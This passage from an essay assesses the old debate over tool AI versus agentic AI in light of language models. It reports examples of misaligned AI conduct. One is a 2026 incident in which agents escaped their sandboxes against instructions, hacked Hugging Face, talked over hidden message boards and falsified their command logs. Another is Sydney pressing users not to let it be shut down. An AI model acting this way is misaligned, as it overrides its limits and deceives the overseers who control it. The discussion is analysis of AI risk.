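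A critic argued that Yudkowsky had made a different mistake by expecting AIs not to understand human concepts and preferences until they were superintelligent, or very slightly before. Everyone agreed that he expected a superintelligence to understand them. The dispute was about what would happen earlier, and language models had acquired much of this understanding while still far from superintelligent.

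This matters for tool AI because one of the four "magical" components in Yudkowsky's 2012 reply was a part that understands what the user wants. Pretraining supplied a lot of that component, and instruction tuning then taught models to use it when someone makes a request. The resulting assistant does something Yudkowsky thought would be very hard to specify in mathematics, and nobody had to specify it. This counts in Karnofsky's favour, but it has no bearing on whether the system has goals, because a model can understand a user's preferences perfectly without sharing them.

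On goals, Yudkowsky has conceded much less, and the website for his later book with Soares still links capability to drive.

Commenters on Soares's 2023 post disagreed over whether language models are evidence against his view that completing long tasks is linked to wanting things. One agreed that the models don't seem to have preferences that stay coherent over time unless a prompt or scaffolding tries to give them some, but said this didn't contradict any of the commenter's past or current views. Another thought Soares had overstated the link and that each new language model obviously provided evidence about it. Base models are evidence against the claim that all intelligent systems want things, but Soares's claim about long tasks has to be tested on agents.

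### Drexler

Of the original participants, Drexler reviewed his own forecasts in the most detail. In January 2019, a month before OpenAI published its first paper on GPT-2, he proposed that advanced AI would develop as a growing collection of services, with agents as components that had limited tasks. Four years later, he went back over the proposal point by point and thought the general model fitted reality quite well, even though language models were far from anything he had anticipated.

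He had imagined specialised systems providing specialised services, but one language model could translate, summarise, answer medical questions and write code. He had also argued that a single general agent would be more complex to build than a set of services. Language models undercut this argument "significantly (but not decisively)" by showing that one system could have a very wide range of abilities. He now thought general agents might be easier to build than he had assumed, and that people would probably develop them even though he saw no compelling reason to.

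Unlike most of the others, Drexler discussed base models separately. In his experience, the base version of GPT-4 quickly drifted away from any character and was more likely to produce something like an internet message board than to behave like a person. He concluded that it was intelligent but not "an AI" in the sense of an intelligent entity. He also thought language models showed that a system could learn a great deal without striving or acting. His account supports the vindication argument's third premise, but it rests partly on his impressions of a model that few outsiders could use.

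He found this "far from reassuring". He wrote that language models showed intelligence could emerge without goals, but that they could also role-play AI systems with goals and so become them. A prompt might get them to pursue a limited task or propose a plan for conquering the world. He therefore accepted both the third premise of the vindication argument and the first objection to it. He expected the main threat to come from people who were careless, malicious or hungry for power.

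Drexler's later essays are more confident. *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, published by January 2026, argues that AI has kept moving in the direction he described, that systems made of many components have become dominant, and that what companies call "agentic" software organises behaviour around particular tasks. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed in *Import AI 441* (2026), crediting Drexler with foreseeing an ecology of AI services instead of a single independent agent.

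However, a system made of many limited models could still be an agent as a whole. A company could use one model to divide up a project, ten to carry out the parts and another to check them. Each would have a limited task, but together they could keep pursuing the project past many obstacles. This is porby's point about where to draw the boundary of a system. Drexler's forecast about architecture could therefore be right even if the critics were also right that such systems would act without waiting for people.

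In *The Platform*, Drexler defends an idea much closer to Karnofsky's original one. He argues that even a superintelligent plan spanning decades can be the product of a limited task, and that the model producing it needs no internal goals or ability to act. He expects people to treat most such plans like generated images, comparing several and discarding nearly all. Base models make it plausible that plans could be produced this way, but choosing among them depends on people continuing to examine them. Yudkowsky doubted in 2012 that people could do this usefully once plans became very complicated.

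### An attempt to score the predictions

On 8 April 2023, West asked whether anyone could now judge the dispute between Karnofsky, Yudkowsky and Gwern. People on Twitter had been citing Yudkowsky's past predictions to argue that nobody should trust him. West also asked how promising it was to base safety plans on AI remaining tool-like.

Their answers differed. Kokotajlo thought it was clear that development was heading by default towards almost exactly the agents MIRI had worried about, and that people would have to coordinate to avoid building them. Addison thought both sides had been fairly wrong and called the result close to a wash. Habryka disagreed with Addison, citing conversations in which Sydney, the persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, tried to persuade users not to let anyone shut it down.

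RobertM, the participant who thought the distinction hardly mattered for safety, also called it confused. He argued that a system that plans better than humans is already aiming at something, and that calling it a tool won't make that aim friendly. He also thought it mattered little whether the developer gave the system the means to act, because people on the internet had shown that they would quickly do this themselves. His argument works for a system that searches for plans that would succeed, but less well for a base model, which produces plans likely to appear in a document.

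In a parallel discussion of West's question, one commenter credited Karnofsky with partly foreseeing the boom in generative AI, but thought Gwern was ultimately winning the debate because people were turning generative models into agents as fast as they could.

| Participant | Verdict | Claim being scored | System in view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | Agents are coming by default | What people will build | Systems after GPT-4 |
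| Addison | Both sides were fairly wrong | Whether generality requires agency, and how general AI would be | GPT-4, a post-trained model |
| Habryka | The models are more agentic than Addison says | Whether predicting humans brings agency with it | Sydney, a chatbot's character |
| RobertM | The distinction is confused | Whether a tool would be safe | Any system that plans better than humans |
| Commenter in the parallel discussion | Karnofsky was right early, but Gwern is winning | Which design is the default, and whether it lasts | Generative models and agents built from them |

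None of the five gave a verdict on a base model alone.

A commenter in the parallel discussion also challenged a story that Soares had used to explain why AI is hard to control. In the story, someone tells a magic broom to fill a cauldron, and it keeps pouring until the room floods, because more water slightly raises the probability that the cauldron is full. The broom also has a reason to stop anyone from switching it off. The commenter argued that a robot controlled by a language model would just fill the cauldron sensibly. If the story were right about how hard it is to give a general system any common-sense goal, the commenter reasoned, GPT-4 would already make many silly mistakes by taking instructions too literally, and it mostly didn't.

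Another commenter credited ChatGPT's sensible behaviour to pretraining on human text, followed by instruction tuning. The cauldron story describes a system that maximises a score someone wrote by hand, so ChatGPT's behaviour is evidence that people found a different way to build a useful system, not that a powerful maximiser would be safe. A third commenter worried that a predictor might learn agency and deception from its training text and behave that way without being asked to.

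#### Kokotajlo's five-year test

Kokotajlo was the only one to say what would prove him wrong. His full test set four conditions for the most advanced general systems five years later:

- They were still basically autocomplete.
- They couldn't take long series of actions, responding to the results, with humans out of the loop.
- They couldn't learn online, meaning that they couldn't keep learning while in use.
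- None of this was because people had coordinated to slow progress towards agents.

The deadline is April 2028, but the second condition has already failed. In a later issue of his newsletter, Clark reports that a system from the start-up Physical Superintelligence, running an unreleased Anthropic model, proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture. This problem, open since 2008, concerns when quantum computers can be exponentially faster than ordinary ones. The system had a complete proof on the third day of its run. It then improved the result twice while working on related problems the company gave it.

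A 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, is even stronger evidence that agents can act without human involvement. Hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke out of their isolated environments against their instructions, took over parts of OpenAI's infrastructure, reached the internet and hacked into Hugging Face. According to Platformer, the agents set up message boards to communicate with each other and falsified records of the commands they had run. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, investigated the agents' behaviour and motivations. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the attack was a major warning shot.

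The third condition is closer to being met, because the parameters of most deployed models are still fixed until developers train a new version. But Kokotajlo would concede only if all four conditions held, so this doesn't affect the outcome.

The test is less informative about his other claim, that these would be almost exactly the agents MIRI had feared. In the Hugging Face attack, agents gained access to computers they were not supposed to control and hid what they had done, much as early writers on AI risk had warned. They also volunteered to end their runs early for the benefit of the group, which looks odd for systems that are supposed to want to survive. But this is consistent with the standard argument, in which survival is a means to a goal and an agent may give up its own run if others will finish the job. Either way, the attack is evidence about post-trained agents. Karnofsky had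 said in his 2025 interview that nobody had yet seen models let loose in an environment try to get money for themselves or set up copies of themselves that people couldn't shut down. He thought future training might change this, so the attack fits his view that the danger depends on how people train and use the models.

### A language model as judge

The attack also prompted Luke Muehlhauser, who ran the Singularity Institute when Karnofsky criticised it, to ask how well the early writers had done. In 2026 he had Anthropic's Claude read four documents from before 2015 and assess how accurate they looked given events up to that summer. He asked which claims were most clearly false or overconfident, then told the model to check its findings and correct any problems. Muehlhauser said he had not vetted Claude's assessments. The table gives his short summaries of them.

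| Document | Muehlhauser's summary of Claude's assessment |
|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's paper on AI and global risk, drafted in 2006 | Mostly right about the shape of the problem, mostly wrong about the shape of the technology |
| Omohundro's paper on the basic drives of AI, 2008 | Some of the drives have now appeared, in AIs unlike those he expected |
| Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, drafted in 2013 | Mostly right about the shape of the problem, mostly wrong about the shape of the technology |
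| The 2013 conversation with Yudkowsky, Karnofsky, Amodei and others | Yudkowsky was both the most wrong and the most prescient person there |

These grades are a weak basis for settling the tool AI debate. The model may have made mistakes that nobody caught, and the chief executive of the company that made it took part in one of the conversations it graded. Muehlhauser also didn't include the main texts of the debate, such as Karnofsky's 2012 critique, Yudkowsky's reply or Gwern's essay.

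Still, the split between problem and technology fits the other verdicts fairly well. Base models support Karnofsky's complaint that Omohundro had built goals into his definition of an AI, because they are capable systems that his definition may not cover. If Omohundro's drives have now appeared in agents, that supports his claim about the systems he defined, but it doesn't show that every capable AI would be one of them.

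An overall verdict can also obscure large differences in how well individual claims have held up. In 2025 Karnofsky said that events had disproved a chart from one of Bostrom's talks. The chart placed a village idiot and Einstein very close together, suggesting that AI would pass from one level to the other almost at once. By then, however, AI had spent more than two years between the village idiot's level and superintelligence. The chart's failure has no bearing on Bostrom's separate warning about a tool's internal search.
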